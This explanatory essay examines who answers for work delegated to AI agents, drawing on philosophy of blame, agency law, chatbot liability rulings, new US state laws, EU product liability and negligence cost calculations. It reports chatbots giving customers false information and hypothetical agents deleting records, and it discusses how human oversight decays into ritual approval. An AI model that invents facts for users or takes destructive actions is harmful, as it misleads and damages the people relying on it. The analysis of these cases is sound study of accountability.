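# Responsibility, ownership and blame when work is delegated to AI agents

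## What responsibility, accountability and ownership mean when an agent does the work

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps and can act on files, accounts or other systems. People now give agents work that they used to do themselves or give to a colleague. Law, management and philosophy have long addressed who answers for work that someone else did, but their ideas developed around people and firms, which others could question, dismiss or sue. An agent has no job to lose and no money to pay damages, so the people and companies around it answer for its work, though it is often unclear which of them. This is partly because everyday English uses "responsible" for several different relations. They usually all apply to the same person when one person does a job, but not when an agent does it.

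### The enrolment example

Camargo (2026), in *It Is Not My Code Anymore*, describes a simple hypothetical failure. A developer asks a large language model to build a feature, and the model writes code containing 1/0, a division by zero. The developer reads the diff (the list of changed lines) without paying close attention and approves it. During enrolment, the program reaches that expression and crashes, which prevents a student from enrolling.

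Camargo asks who produced the expression, who should have caught it, who must restore the service and who owed the student a working one. Two further questions are who compensates her if she loses a place because of the missed deadline, and who feels that the code is theirs.

Suppose a university runs the service. The model produced the line. The developer should have caught it, and perhaps so should whoever designed the automatic tests. The operations staff have to get enrolment running again, although they never saw the change. If anyone owes the student money, it is probably the university, because it promised her the service. The person who thinks of the enrolment code as their own may be someone else, such as a programmer who designed that part of the system three years ago and still takes it personally when it breaks. If one freelancer had written, run and sold the whole service, most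 of these roles would belong to the same person and nobody would need to distinguish them.

### Causal and moral responsibility

Causal responsibility means having contributed to an outcome. The model, the approval and, further back, the people who produced the model's training data all contributed to the crash. Camargo argues that lengthening such a chain may help an investigation but does not give everyone in it the same responsibility. Assigning responsibility requires a relevant contribution, a duty that applied to the contributor, and evidence connecting the two.

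Moral responsibility asks for more than a contribution. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* gives the case of a person who flips a switch and sets off an explosion that they had no reason to expect. They caused it, but whether they are to blame is doubtful. (People also say "responsible" when they mean that someone has an obligation. The operations staff are responsible for restoring enrolment in that sense, and they have done nothing wrong.)

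Philosophers usually hold that moral responsibility requires enough control over an action and enough knowledge of what one is doing. The developer clearly had enough control, since they could have withheld approval. It is less clear that they knew enough, because they did not know that the line was there.

Ignorance often excuses people from blame, but not always. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018), John presses a wall button, thinking it is a light switch. It starts a treadmill that Mary is standing on, and she falls and breaks an arm. If John had no way of knowing, he seems blameless. If he walked past a conspicuous warning sign above the button, most philosophers think his ignorance is his own fault and does not excuse him. Holly Smith calls the earlier lapse a "benighting act", something a person does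 or fails to do that leaves them ignorant later, and skimming a diff looks like a clear example.

Philosophers disagree about when a person is to blame for a benighting act, meaning one that leaves them ignorant of something they should have known. Some hold that the person is to blame only if they realised at the time that the act was wrong and what it might lead to, or if their failure to realise this traces back to an earlier act they performed knowingly. On that view, a developer who thinks "I ought to read this properly" and then doesn't is blameworthy, while one who skims out of habit, sincerely believing that this is what a review is, may well have an excuse. Critics usually reply that this excuses too many people. A babysitter who forgets an infant's allergy and feeds her the wrong food seems to be at fault even though the allergy never crossed their mind, and nobody should escape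 blame just by not thinking about what they are doing.

This matters because most careless approvals are presumably habitual. The reply looks stronger where checking is the person's job, because that job consists of bringing the relevant facts to mind. It does not help where nobody could have known or controlled enough. Philosophers call such a case a responsibility gap, meaning a harm for which no one seems to meet the conditions for responsibility.

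### Accountability, liability and blame

Accountability is a relation between people or organisations, whereas moral responsibility is a fact about one person. Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, wrote about the institutions of the European Union, but his definition applies well to other settings. Under this definition, an actor must explain and justify their conduct to a forum, which can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A forum can be a superior, a court, an audit office, a parliament or a journalist.

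Scholars disagree over whether the definition should include consequences or whether reporting and debate are enough. Bovens includes them because, he argues, an actor who faces no possible sanction is only volunteering information. He defines consequences broadly, so that they include both fines and having to explain oneself in front of television cameras. He also denies that transparency amounts to accountability, because publishing information does not guarantee that any particular body will scrutinise it. If a university published a log of every action its coding agent took, that alone would not make anyone accountable for the crash. Somebody would also have to be able to ask the developer why they approved the change, and to act on the answer.

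That person may have little evidence to work from. *Where Accountability Lives* (Farrag and Saber, 2026) compared the documentation of four coding agents with the contracts that govern their output. The contracts require the customer to check the output, but the paper found no record in the documentation it collected that would show whether anyone had done so. An approval shows that someone with the right to approve did so, but it doesn't show what that person understood.

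Liability is the legal duty to compensate for harm or accept a penalty. It can fall on a party that did nothing blameworthy, and contracts can shift its cost to another party. Treude (2026), in *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering*, read 14 policy documents covering nine AI coding tools and found that, across the tools, customers generally get the rights to the output and are responsible for its correctness and legality. Several providers also require customers to indemnify them, which means covering the provider's losses from certain claims. Anthropic caps its total liability at $100 or the amount the customer paid, whichever is greater. Such terms help determine which company bears the cost, but the student has not signed them, and they don't determine whether she has a claim against the university.

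Blame is a response to a person judged morally responsible for something wrong or bad. A person can be blamed without being liable, as when colleagues blame the developer and the university pays. People can also blame the wrong person. A "moral crumple zone" is a human who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it.

### Authorship and psychological ownership

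Authorship concerns who produced the work. Camargo takes the strict view that a developer who directed the job and reviewed the result still did not produce what the model wrote. An art director shapes a picture without making every mark in it. "My code" can mean code that I wrote, but also code that I inherited or maintain, or that people expect me to fix.

Other researchers describe programming with AI as a joint practice in which authorship develops through the back-and-forth. Camargo does not really dispute this, but he objects that an investigator cannot learn from "we co-created it" who had to do what. His objection seems right whichever account of authorship one prefers. Legal title is a further, separate question, since contracts can give a customer rights in code that the customer never wrote.

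Psychological ownership is the feeling that something is one's own, whether or not one legally owns it. In *The State of Psychological Ownership*, Pierce, Kostova and Dirks trace it to motives such as the wish to be effective and the need for an identity. They argue that it grows through controlling something, knowing it intimately and investing oneself in it. Delegation to an agent weakens all three. The developer in the example controlled the code only by instructing the agent and approving its work, had only glanced at the code, and had invested very little in it. The theory predicts that the developer would hardly feel the code was theirs.

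Whether that matters depends on how feeling ownership affects what people do. In *Towards a Theory of Psychological Ownership in Organizations*, a working paper on the same theory, Pierce, Dirks and Kostova speculated that people with a strong sense of ownership would take on more responsibility and make sacrifices for the thing they own, but that some would also hoard information and decisions. However, in a study of 30 people by Seo, Deldari and Mentis, which Camargo summarises, participants' willingness to accept accountability for production systems stayed comparatively stable even though they felt less possession of code as the AI contributed more to it. It is easy to say one would answer for a failure before it happens, and Camargo notes that evidence of how people behave afterwards is still missing.

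### The parties

The same few roles recur whenever someone delegates work to an agent.

| Party | Who it is | In the enrolment example |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | The company that makes or sells the model or agent | The company behind the model that wrote 1/0 |
| Deployer | The organisation that puts the agent to use in its own work or services | The university |
| Delegator | The person or organisation that gives the agent the task | The developer |
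| Named owner | The person on record as answerable for that particular agent | Perhaps the head of student systems, perhaps nobody |
| Reviewer | The person who checks the output before it takes effect | The developer again |
| Affected person | Whoever bears the result | The student |

The developer appears twice because the person who wanted the feature also decides whether it is good enough. This is common but not ideal. Contracts often use the term "user" for the customer, while the European Union's AI Act uses "deployer".

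Agents now do enough work unattended to clearly separate these roles. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reported that agents at OpenAI finish, without human help, 46 per cent of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the preceding six months still involved at least one human intervention.

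Treude observes that the contracts still treat everything an agent does as the customer's own use of a tool, however much of it the agent did alone. This is reasonable for a program that suggests the next line of code, because the customer sees each suggestion before accepting it. It is much less obviously reasonable when the customer writes one instruction and comes back hours later to a finished change across many files.

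### When accountability is real

Contracts and organisation charts can make almost anyone formally answerable for an agent's work. A person is really accountable for that work only if they have the authority to decide on it, the information and time to judge it, and the power to refuse it, and if they face consequences for failing to check it. If any of these is missing, an outsider can learn very little from the person's name on the approval.

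Research on human oversight of AI supports most of this test. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) argues that an overseer needs four things to reduce risk: causal power over the system or its effects, adequate knowledge of the situation, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. It adds that the first three are together enough for moral responsibility. If an organisation appoints an overseer who lacks the knowledge, for example, the appointment doesn't protect it, and the overseer is hard to blame fairly when something goes wrong.

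Reviewers also need enough time. *The Responsibility Vacuum* (Romanchuk and Bondar, 2026) distinguishes authority over a decision from the capacity for it, meaning the ability to work out, before the decision is due, what it does and how it could fail. Even an expert lacks this capacity if they have only two minutes for each change, or if they see only that the automatic tests passed and never the code. Agents can multiply the decisions that await approval without giving reviewers more time to make them. Past some point, reviewers keep approving changes they no longer understand, which Romanchuk and Bondar call ritual review. The paper presents an argument without data and does not estimate where that point lies, though it is hard to deny that every reviewer has one.

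An overseer's power to refuse can exist only on paper. Sterz and colleagues warn of "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that doesn't work or a workplace that ignores the overseer's objections. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) separates the overseer's ability to act from the feasibility of acting, and counts effort, delay and damage to reputation under feasibility. A reviewer who can reject a change only by holding up a release the whole company is waiting for has less power than the formal rules grant. People seem to notice when they lack a real choice. In the experiment behind *Don't blame me* (2026), participants who oversaw a drone without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and its crash, than those who had one.

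The idea of consequences comes from Bovens, whereas Sterz and colleagues rely on good intentions. Intentions matter, but an outsider cannot inspect them, while anyone can ask what happened to the last person who approved something without reading it. Reviewers should face consequences for failing to check a change, but not for missing a subtle fault after reading it carefully, since careful reading is what the role demands.

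Camargo's example leaves out the facts needed to judge the developer's responsibility. If this was the only change to review on a quiet morning, the developer had everything they needed, and 1/0 is not a subtle fault. If it was the sixtieth that day and a manager routinely overrode rejections, the developer lacked both the time to review it properly and the power to refuse it, and the university should ask who set that pace.

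An overloaded reviewer who approves sixty changes, knowing that they cannot check them all, misleads everyone who relies on the approvals. They are still answerable for not saying that they were overloaded, if they could have done so without putting their job at risk.

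## Establishing what the delegator still answers for

A delegator can hand over the authority to do a piece of work but can rarely hand over the responsibility for it. A person who takes on the work becomes responsible too, but when an AI agent takes it on, nobody new becomes responsible except, to a limited extent, the company that sells the agent. The delegator usually keeps accountability and most legal duties, but may not deserve blame for a failure they had no control over.

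### The management maxim

Managers often learn that they can delegate authority but not responsibility. Henri Fayol, a French mining executive, argued in his influential *General and Industrial Management* (1916) that whoever exercises authority over work should also answer for it. In the 1940s the British management writer Lyndall Urwick held that a person's authority and responsibility should match, and that a superior's responsibility for the acts of subordinates is absolute. Under US Army doctrine, commanders may give subordinates authority but still answer for everything their unit does or fails to do.

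Urwick's two principles are compatible only if superiors have some control over their subordinates. They normally do, because they can train, question and dismiss them, so it is fair to hold managers responsible for work they didn't do themselves. The maxim also removes the temptation to escape responsibility for a risky task by delegating it. In *A Theory of Agency Law*, Dalley sees a similar purpose in the law, which lets people act through others without letting them escape the consequences.

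Suppose the head of student systems at the university asks a programmer to change the enrolment code. The programmer now answers for the change. The head can demand an explanation, the university can discipline the programmer, and the programmer can refuse to release code that isn't ready. The head still answers for choosing that programmer and setting the deadline. Delegating the work has added a second responsible person, who has reasons to be careful even when nobody is watching.

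An agent in the programmer's place has no such reasons. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) note that under current American tort law (the law of civil wrongs such as negligence), an AI system cannot be a defendant, bear fault or compensate a victim. An agent can explain what it did, but someone has to check the explanation, and the agent loses nothing if the explanation is false, so it is not accountable in Bovens's sense. Switching the agent off may prevent a repeat, but it does not penalize the agent.

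The analyst firm RedMonk quotes a maxim attributed to a 1970s IBM presentation, which held that computers must never make management decisions because nobody can hold them accountable. Organisations have not followed this advice. From the same premise, the law firm Baker Botts concludes that when computers do make decisions, accountability shifts to whoever built, modified or deployed them.

### The case for the overseer without control

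Fayol's principle also supports an objection to the maxim. If responsibility should match authority, a person who oversees an agent but cannot understand or stop it should not be fully responsible for what it does. The conditions that Sterz and colleagues set for an overseer's moral responsibility support the same conclusion. The maxim seems harsh for a reviewer who has sixty changes to approve in a day.

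Even military law, the usual model for the maxim, allows for this. Under the Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court, commanders are criminally responsible for crimes by forces under their effective control only if they knew or should have known about them and failed to take reasonable measures within their power. A commander may have to explain any failure in the unit, and may be removed from command because of it, without being criminally responsible.

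The same split makes sense for agents. It is reasonable to expect delegators to explain failures they couldn't have prevented, because the explanation may show that nobody could have prevented them and that the arrangement has to change. Punishing delegators for such failures is much harder to justify. Some legislators now accept that overseers need certain means to do their job. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, a 2026 law on automated decisions about people, defines "meaningful human review" as review by someone with the authority to approve, modify or override the decision. The reviewer must have training and enough information to understand the system's output, must consider the primary evidence, and must not simply default to the output. The definition doesn't include enough time for the review, which a reviewer also needs.

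However, the objection doesn't excuse everyone who lacked control at the moment of failure. It excuses a reviewer who had too much to check, but the manager decided how much the agent could do and how many people would watch it. If the manager gave the agent more work than anyone could supervise, they caused the lack of control and are still responsible.

### Employees and contractors

The law's version of the maxim is vicarious liability, which is liability for a wrong that someone else committed. An employer is liable for a tort that an employee commits within the scope of their employment, even if it hired and supervised the employee carefully. The employee is generally liable as well. The rule appears in the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American common law that is excerpted in Open Casebook's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts*.

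An employer can avoid liability if the employee was on what lawyers call a "frolic", meaning business of their own. A typical case is a delivery driver who borrows the van for a weekend trip and hits someone.

The maxim is weaker when the work goes to an independent contractor, who can take on responsibility along with the work. A client who hires a competent contractor is generally not liable for the contractor's negligence, largely because the client doesn't control how the contractor works.

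The exception is a nondelegable duty, whose holder can hire someone else to do the work but remains answerable for how they do it. In Woodland v Essex County Council (2013), a ten-year-old girl had suffered a serious brain injury during a school swimming lesson run by a contractor. The UK Supreme Court held that the education authority owed her a duty to see that whoever gave the lesson took care, and that choosing a suitable contractor was not enough to meet it. The court reasoned partly that she depended on the school, had no say in how it arranged the lesson, and was receiving part of the education the school had undertaken to provide. People who depend on an organisation's service are often in a similar position when it hands part of that service to an AI agent, but a case about a child in a school's care does not show that every customer is owed the same duty.

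### Software as an instrument

An AI agent is not an agent in the legal sense, so it does not simply take the employee's place. In law, agency is a relationship in which one person (the principal) agrees that another (the agent) will act on their behalf and under their control, and the agent consents. Both must be persons, a category that includes companies. *Agency Law in Cyberspace* (DeMott, 2006) explains that a computer program can be neither principal nor agent because it cannot hold rights or obligations. The common law treats it as an instrument of whoever uses it, like a typewriter or a fax machine. DeMott was writing about programs that made transactions within fixed constraints, but *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) also treats today's agents as software and agency law as an imperfect fit for them.

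Desai and Riedl describe an assistant whose boss asks them to get an urgent document to a city 250 miles away by 9 a.m. and gives no further instructions. The assistant picks a $150 courier over alternatives at $100 and $75. Their authority to do so depends on whether they reasonably believed the boss wanted this. An assistant who exceeded their authority may have to answer to the boss for it. If a software agent books the courier, a court has no assistant to question, and the user has to pay the bill and can perhaps complain to the provider.

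DeMott also argues that a malfunctioning program, even if nobody anticipated the malfunction, is not like an employee on a frolic (one who has gone off on business of their own). A deployer therefore can't avoid liability by arguing that its agent was on a frolic, a defence that employers can sometimes use for their staff.

In negligence, though, it may be better off. An employer answers for an employee's carelessness without having been careless itself, but software cannot be careless in the legal sense, so there is no wrong by the software for the employer to answer for. The person harmed generally has to find carelessness in a human being or a company, or rely on a different kind of claim. In the enrolment example the developer's skimming might be enough, and the university would then be vicariously liable for the developer. If the university had let the agent release changes with no review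 at all, the student would have to show that this arrangement was itself careless. That is probably not difficult for a system that decides whether people can study, but it is an extra step. (Many courts also restrict negligence claims for purely financial loss, so she may do better to rely on the university's contract with her.)

### The chatbot cases

The best-known ruling on the question is Moffatt v. Air Canada, which the Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia decided in 2024. According to the tribunal's account, reproduced on the law blog barnoldlaw (2024), Jake Moffatt consulted the chatbot on the airline's website in November 2022, after a grandmother's death. The chatbot suggested that passengers could apply for a bereavement fare after booking. Moffatt booked a flight and later learned from employees that the airline did not allow this.

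In the passage that Sookman (2024) quotes in *Moffatt v Air Canada*, the airline argued, without explaining why, that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member described this as "in effect" a claim that the chatbot was a separate entity, and rejected it because the chatbot was just a part of the airline's website. Commentators often report that Air Canada itself called the chatbot a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The airline's argument would have been strange even about human staff, since companies regularly answer for what their employees tell customers.

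The tribunal held the airline liable for its own carelessness, not merely because the chatbot was wrong. Mondaq's *It was my chatbot not me* reports the tribunal's findings that the airline owed Moffatt a duty of care, that it negligently made an untrue statement, and that Moffatt lost money by relying on it. This is the result one would expect if the chatbot is an instrument. The airline had to pay $812.02 in damages and fees.

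A German court went further in May 2026. The consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW had sued Aesthetify, a cosmetic treatment company, because its chatbot falsely told users that the company's two managing directors were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. Aesthetify argued that the chatbot worked autonomously, that nobody could trace its answers to a human decision, and that its contractor had trained the chatbot only on the company's own accurate texts. The Higher Regional Court of Hamm rejected this defence. It treated the chatbot as a tool that the company had chosen to use and sufficiently controlled, so the chatbot's answers were the company's own commercial conduct.

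Aesthetify had easily stopped the false answers after a complaint by adding an instruction and a filter for the German word for "specialist", which the court took as evidence of control. The court added that even if the company were liable only for a lack of care, the company should have expected patients to ask about the doctors' qualifications and the chatbot to invent an answer. German unfair competition law also made the company answerable for the contractor it had hired, which is close to a nondelegable duty. The court did not decide whether the result would differ if a user had provoked a false answer with a leading question.

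DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) describes the ruling as one against the doctors, but the judgment is against their company. A company, like an AI agent, cannot be imprisoned, but the doctors are still exposed because the court threatened to detain the managing directors if the company culpably breaks the order.

As of June 2026, the judgment was not final and could be appealed to the Federal Court of Justice, according to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026). DLA Piper knew of no comparable American decision at that time, but other cases outside the United States have had similar results. Techdirt's *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims* describes a Munich injunction against Google over false statements about two publishers in its AI search summaries, which the court treated as Google's own words. Astris Law's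 *AI agent liability* recounts that the hotel site Trivago paid $44.7 million in penalties in Australia for misleading conduct, including the way its algorithm ranked hotels.

These cases are good evidence that a company cannot deny responsibility for what its software tells the public. They are weaker evidence about agents that delete files or spend money, where the claimant may have to prove negligence and the company's control is harder to show. Aesthetify could block one predictable false answer with a filter, but no deployer can list everything an agent might do over several hours.

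### California's AB 316

California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, added section 1714.46 to the state's Civil Code. Under this section, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm cannot argue in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316* (2025) acknowledged that no defendant was known to have won with this argument, so the law is largely preventive.

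Business groups objected that courts might read the bill as excluding any evidence about how an AI system behaved. The final text answers them by preserving every other defence. If a company's agent wipes a client's records, the company may still try to show that:

- the records were lost for some other reason, such as a disk failure
- it could not reasonably have foreseen the loss
- another person or company, perhaps the provider or the client, was partly at fault

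The claimant still has to prove the rest of the case, because the statute does not make anyone liable who would not otherwise be.

A company can no longer argue that the agent acted by itself, but it can still argue that the agent's actions were unforeseeable, and the same evidence may support both arguments. Courts will have to decide how specific the prediction must be. It would be sensible to ask whether the company could foresee that an agent with permission to delete records might delete the wrong ones. If courts instead asked whether it could foresee the exact sequence of commands, companies could avoid responsibility on much the same grounds as before.

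### Dividing liability with the provider

AB 316 lets a deployer point to the provider's fault but gives no rule for dividing liability between them. Colorado's Senate Bill 26-189, which applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027, requires courts to divide liability between an automated system's developer and its deployer according to their relative fault. This rule covers only lawsuits under state anti-discrimination law over important decisions about people, such as those on jobs, loans or education enrolment, that the system materially influenced.

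The developer is liable only if the deployer used the system in a way that the developer intended, documented, advertised or contracted for. A university that ranked applicants with a tool sold for that purpose could share liability with the seller, but one that improvised a ranking with a general-purpose assistant might well bear it alone. The law also voids most contract terms that would make one party cover liability for the other's discriminatory acts or omissions, though it still allows insurance. As in California, using automated technology is not a defence.

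The student in the enrolment example would gain nothing from this rule, because a crash is not a discriminatory decision about her.

The European Union addresses this through product law. Its revised Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and member states have until that date to write it into national law. Van Hövell (2026), in *Künstliche Intelligenz trifft Medical Device Regulation*, a talk on AI and medical devices, still listed Germany's version as a government draft in June 2026. The directive counts software as a product, including cloud software, and makes its manufacturer liable for harm caused by a defect, without proof of carelessness. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court may presume a defect or a causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely. The manufacturer cannot use a contract to exclude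 this liability towards the injured person.

The directive returns to providers some of the responsibility that their terms of service place on customers, but only for certain harms. It compensates individuals for death, injury, damage to property, and loss of data that they don't use professionally. It doesn't compensate a company whose agent destroys its business database, or a student whose agent causes them to miss a deadline. A deployer normally counts as a user of the product, but it can count as a manufacturer if it substantially modifies the software and puts the modified version into service.

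### Listing the duties

Before handing over a task, a delegator can list the duties it will still answer for. The list's quality depends on the legal advice behind it, but even a rough list will show duties that nobody has thought about.

1. Write down everyone whom a failure could harm or who could demand an explanation, including customers, employees and regulators, and what the organisation owes each of them.
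2. For each duty, assume that using an agent changes nothing, and look for a specific law or agreement that proves otherwise.
3. Read the provider's contract and note what the provider promises to do itself, what costs it will cover and up to what limit. As Astris Law points out, these terms bind only the provider and its customer. They may repay the customer for a loss, but they don't release it from a duty to anyone else.
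4. Mark the duties that no contract can move. These include duties to people who haven't agreed to a change, nondelegable duties, and personal ones such as those a lawyer takes on by signing a court filing.
5. Treat everything left over as the delegator's own, and don't start the work until someone has the time and authority to perform each of these duties.

For the enrolment service, the list might begin like this:

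| Duty | Where it lies | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Giving students a working service | Cannot pass | The university promised it to them, and they have not released it |
| Not discriminating in admissions | Cannot pass | The law imposes it, though a developer may also be liable |
| Checking code before release | Stays with the university | It could hire a firm to do this, but the provider has not agreed to |
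| Keeping the model available and the provider's own systems secure | Passes to the provider | Only as far as the contract promises it |
| Paying for losses from a faulty model | Cost may pass in part | The contract may cap or exclude what the provider pays |

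## Deciding whether to delegate work that cannot be checked

A delegator who knows which duties they will keep still has to decide whether to delegate the work at all. That decision can itself be blameworthy, most clearly when an error would be serious and nobody can check the agent's work before it takes effect. Delegators in this position can offer the excuse that nobody could have predicted what the agent would do. Philosophers have argued about this excuse for more than twenty years.

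### The responsibility gap argument

In 2004 the philosopher Matthias, in *The responsibility gap*, argued that learning machines upset the usual way of assigning responsibility. People normally hold a machine's manufacturer or operator responsible for what it does, on the assumption that they can know how it will behave. With a machine that learns, they can't. The argument has four steps:

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they can predict and control it.
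2. Nobody can predict or control a learning machine well enough.
3. The machine itself is not the kind of thing that can bear responsibility.
4. When it causes harm, therefore, nobody is responsible.

Matthias thought society had to choose between giving up such machines, which he considered unrealistic, and living with the gap. Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about autonomous weapons in 2007, but concluded that armies should not use them. If a weapon that picks its own targets commits a war crime, it seems unfair to blame the programmer, who could not foresee the choice, or the commander, who did not make it, and nobody can punish the weapon. A single university can quite easily keep a programmer on its enrolment code, even though a whole society may find it hard to give up a technology.

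The second step is too strong for today's agents. A company that has run an agent on many thousands of tasks can say roughly how often it deletes a record by mistake, even though nobody can predict which record it will delete. Insurers can likewise estimate how often drivers crash without knowing which drivers will. The Stanford Encyclopedia's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* presents Matthias's claim as a matter of degree, in which the less people can control a technology, the less others can reasonably hold them responsible for it. This version is more plausible, but it leaves somebody with some responsibility in nearly every real case.

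Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci argue that Matthias described only one of four gaps:

- **Culpability gap:** nobody can fairly be blamed for the harm.
- **Moral accountability gap:** the people involved cannot understand or explain what they did with the system's help.
- **Public accountability gap:** citizens cannot get an explanation of decisions that public bodies made with it.
- **Active responsibility gap:** the people who build and use the system are not aware, able or motivated enough to prevent harm in the first place.

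Disciplining someone for the enrolment crash would at best deal with the culpability gap. The student might still never learn why she couldn't enrol, and the reviewers would be no better at catching the next fault.

### Tracing responsibility back

The most common reply to Matthias is that people can be responsible for an earlier decision even if they couldn't control what followed. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car at the moment of the crash, but we blame them for drinking when they knew they would drive. Similarly, a deployer may be unable to control an agent once it is running, but they could control whether to start it and what it could access. The agent's unpredictability is a weak excuse if they knew about it, because someone who gives such a system the power to delete customer records is knowingly risking other people's property.

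Holly Smith's 1983 account of culpable ignorance concerns people who do wrong unknowingly because of an earlier lapse, which Smith calls a benighting act. A manager who skips the tests that would have revealed an agent's tendency to delete things commits such an act, and then unwittingly does wrong by letting the agent work on live records. Smith asked whether such a person is to blame for the later wrong as well, or only for the earlier lapse. Suppose managers at two companies skip the same tests, and only one company loses its customers' records. If the managers are to blame only for the lapse, they are equally blameworthy, and the lucky company should discipline its manager just as the unlucky one does. Hardly any organisation does this, but it would be a good habit, because careless delegation usually turns out fine for a while.

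Tracing depends on what the delegator could have known, as well as what they could have prevented. Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, call someone "counterfactually" responsible for an outcome if they had an action that would have guaranteed its prevention, whatever anyone else did. By this definition, a delegator who was free to keep the work is responsible for everything the agent does. The definition also applies to Naumov's uncle, who braked at a yellow light and was hit by the lorry behind. Only he was counterfactually responsible, because only he could have guaranteed that there would be no collision, by driving on. Yet most people would hesitate to blame him for trying to obey the law, unless he had realised that the lorry couldn't stop.

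*Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems* (Porter, 2021) covers cases where nobody realised that harm could occur. Responsibility for a harm that nobody foresaw can be traced back to an earlier failure, since not thinking of it may have been the delegator's own fault. Tracing fails if nobody could reasonably have been expected to foresee the harm. Suppose a company tests an agent thoroughly, and the provider then replaces the underlying model overnight without telling anyone. If the new version deletes a client's files the next morning, nothing the company did earlier was careless. If the company kept the agent running after that, it would not have the same excuse for further deletions a week later.

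Tracing can also fail because no single person made the decision. Jiang and Naumov describe American states where a prisoner on death row receives clemency only if both a board and the governor support it. If both refuse, neither alone could have saved the prisoner, so neither is counterfactually responsible. A company creates the same gap in responsibility if stopping an agent project requires both the head of security and the head of product to object. Letting either of them stop the project removes the gap, but if neither does, each can later blame the other. Having them decide in turn solves neither problem.

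Some philosophers deny that there is a responsibility gap. One argument is that an agent has no standing to act on its own behalf, so anyone who uses it for their own purposes has accepted responsibility before it starts. This is close to how the law treats software as an instrument, and it supports making the user pay damages better than it supports blaming them. Another is that if everyone took reasonable care, the harm was an accident, and an accident doesn't need a culprit. This seems right about blame, but it depends heavily on what counts as "reasonable care", a standard that courts have much more experience applying than philosophers do.

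### Careless choosing, supervising and entrusting

Unlike vicarious liability, three other kinds of claim depend on the delegator's own carelessness. They resemble tracing because a court looks back from the harm to an earlier decision.

| Claim | Ordinary example | What to ask about an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Negligent selection | A firm hires a van driver without checking for a licence | Did anyone test the agent on this kind of work, or look up its known failures? |
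| Negligent supervision | The firm ignores complaints about the driver's speeding | Did anyone look at what the agent was doing, and act on early errors? |
| Negligent entrustment | Someone lends a car to a friend who is obviously drunk | Did the agent get access to something it could badly damage and did not need? |

These claims developed around people and do not transfer neatly to AI agents. In many American courts, a negligent hiring claim succeeds only if the employee also committed a wrong, which software cannot do. A claimant can still argue in an ordinary negligence claim that the deployer was careless in choosing the agent or in deciding what it could access. Even under California's AB 316, the deployer may reply that it took every precaution worth taking.

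Entrustment is probably the most useful of the three ideas for someone deciding whether to delegate. It is hard to judge how good an agent is and tedious to watch it, but anyone with an administrator's account can see what it can delete.

### The negligence calculation

Lawyers often explain reasonable care with a formula that the American judge Learned Hand set out in 1947, in a case about a barge that broke loose with nobody aboard. Reasonable care requires a precaution if it costs less than the expected loss it prevents, which is the probability of the harm multiplied by its size.

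Suppose a company gives an agent 1,000 maintenance tasks a month on its customers' databases. The agent makes one destructive error per 5,000 tasks, and each error costs $200,000. That is 0.2 errors a month, so the expected loss is 0.2 × $200,000 = $40,000 a month, or $40 per task. Having a person check each task before it takes effect would cost $15 per task, or $15,000 a month.

The check costs $15,000 a month. If it catches 70 per cent of the errors, it saves $28,000 a month, and the company would be careless to go without it. If it catches only 20 per cent, because the changes are too long or too technical for the reviewer to follow, it saves $8,000 and is not worth having. It breaks even at 37.5 per cent.

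That does not entitle the company to run the agent unchecked, because the formula applies to every precaution, not just the first one considered. Suppose the company takes away the agent's permission to delete anything and pays staff $5,000 a month to do the deletions instead, which prevents 90 per cent of the losses.

| Arrangement | Cost of precaution per month | Expected loss left | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
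| No precaution | $0 | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| Check that catches 70% | $15,000 | $12,000 | $27,000 |
| Check that catches 20% | $15,000 | $32,000 | $47,000 |
| No permission to delete | $5,000 | $4,000 | $9,000 |

Once the agent has lost that permission, even the good check is no longer worth its price for this kind of error, because it would save only $2,800 of the remaining $4,000.

Whether to delegate depends on how much the agent saves. If it is $30 per task cheaper than staff who would make no such errors, it saves the company $30,000 a month. That is less than the $40,000 the company can expect to lose from the agent's errors, so it should not run the agent without precautions. The company would come out $3,000 a month ahead with the good check, or $21,000 ahead with the narrower permission. If it can arrange neither, it should have staff do the work.

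The hardest number to obtain is the error rate. An agent that makes one destructive error per 5,000 tasks will get through a month of 1,000 tasks without any about 82 per cent of the time, so a clean first month proves very little. A rough statistical rule is that after n tasks without an error, one can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below 3/n. The company would therefore need 15,000 clean tasks, or fifteen months of work, to be that confident of a rate below one in 5,000. (The reviewer's catch rate is much easier to find out, by planting known errors and counting how many the reviewer stops.)

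Companies also tend to count only their own losses, whereas the formula includes customers' losses in full. If $180,000 of each $200,000 loss falls on customers, the company's own expected loss is only $4,000 a month, and every precaution in the table looks like a waste of money. Some harms, such as a death, are hard to include in any such calculation, which is a reason to keep agents away from uncheckable work that could cause them.

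### The Medicare portal breach

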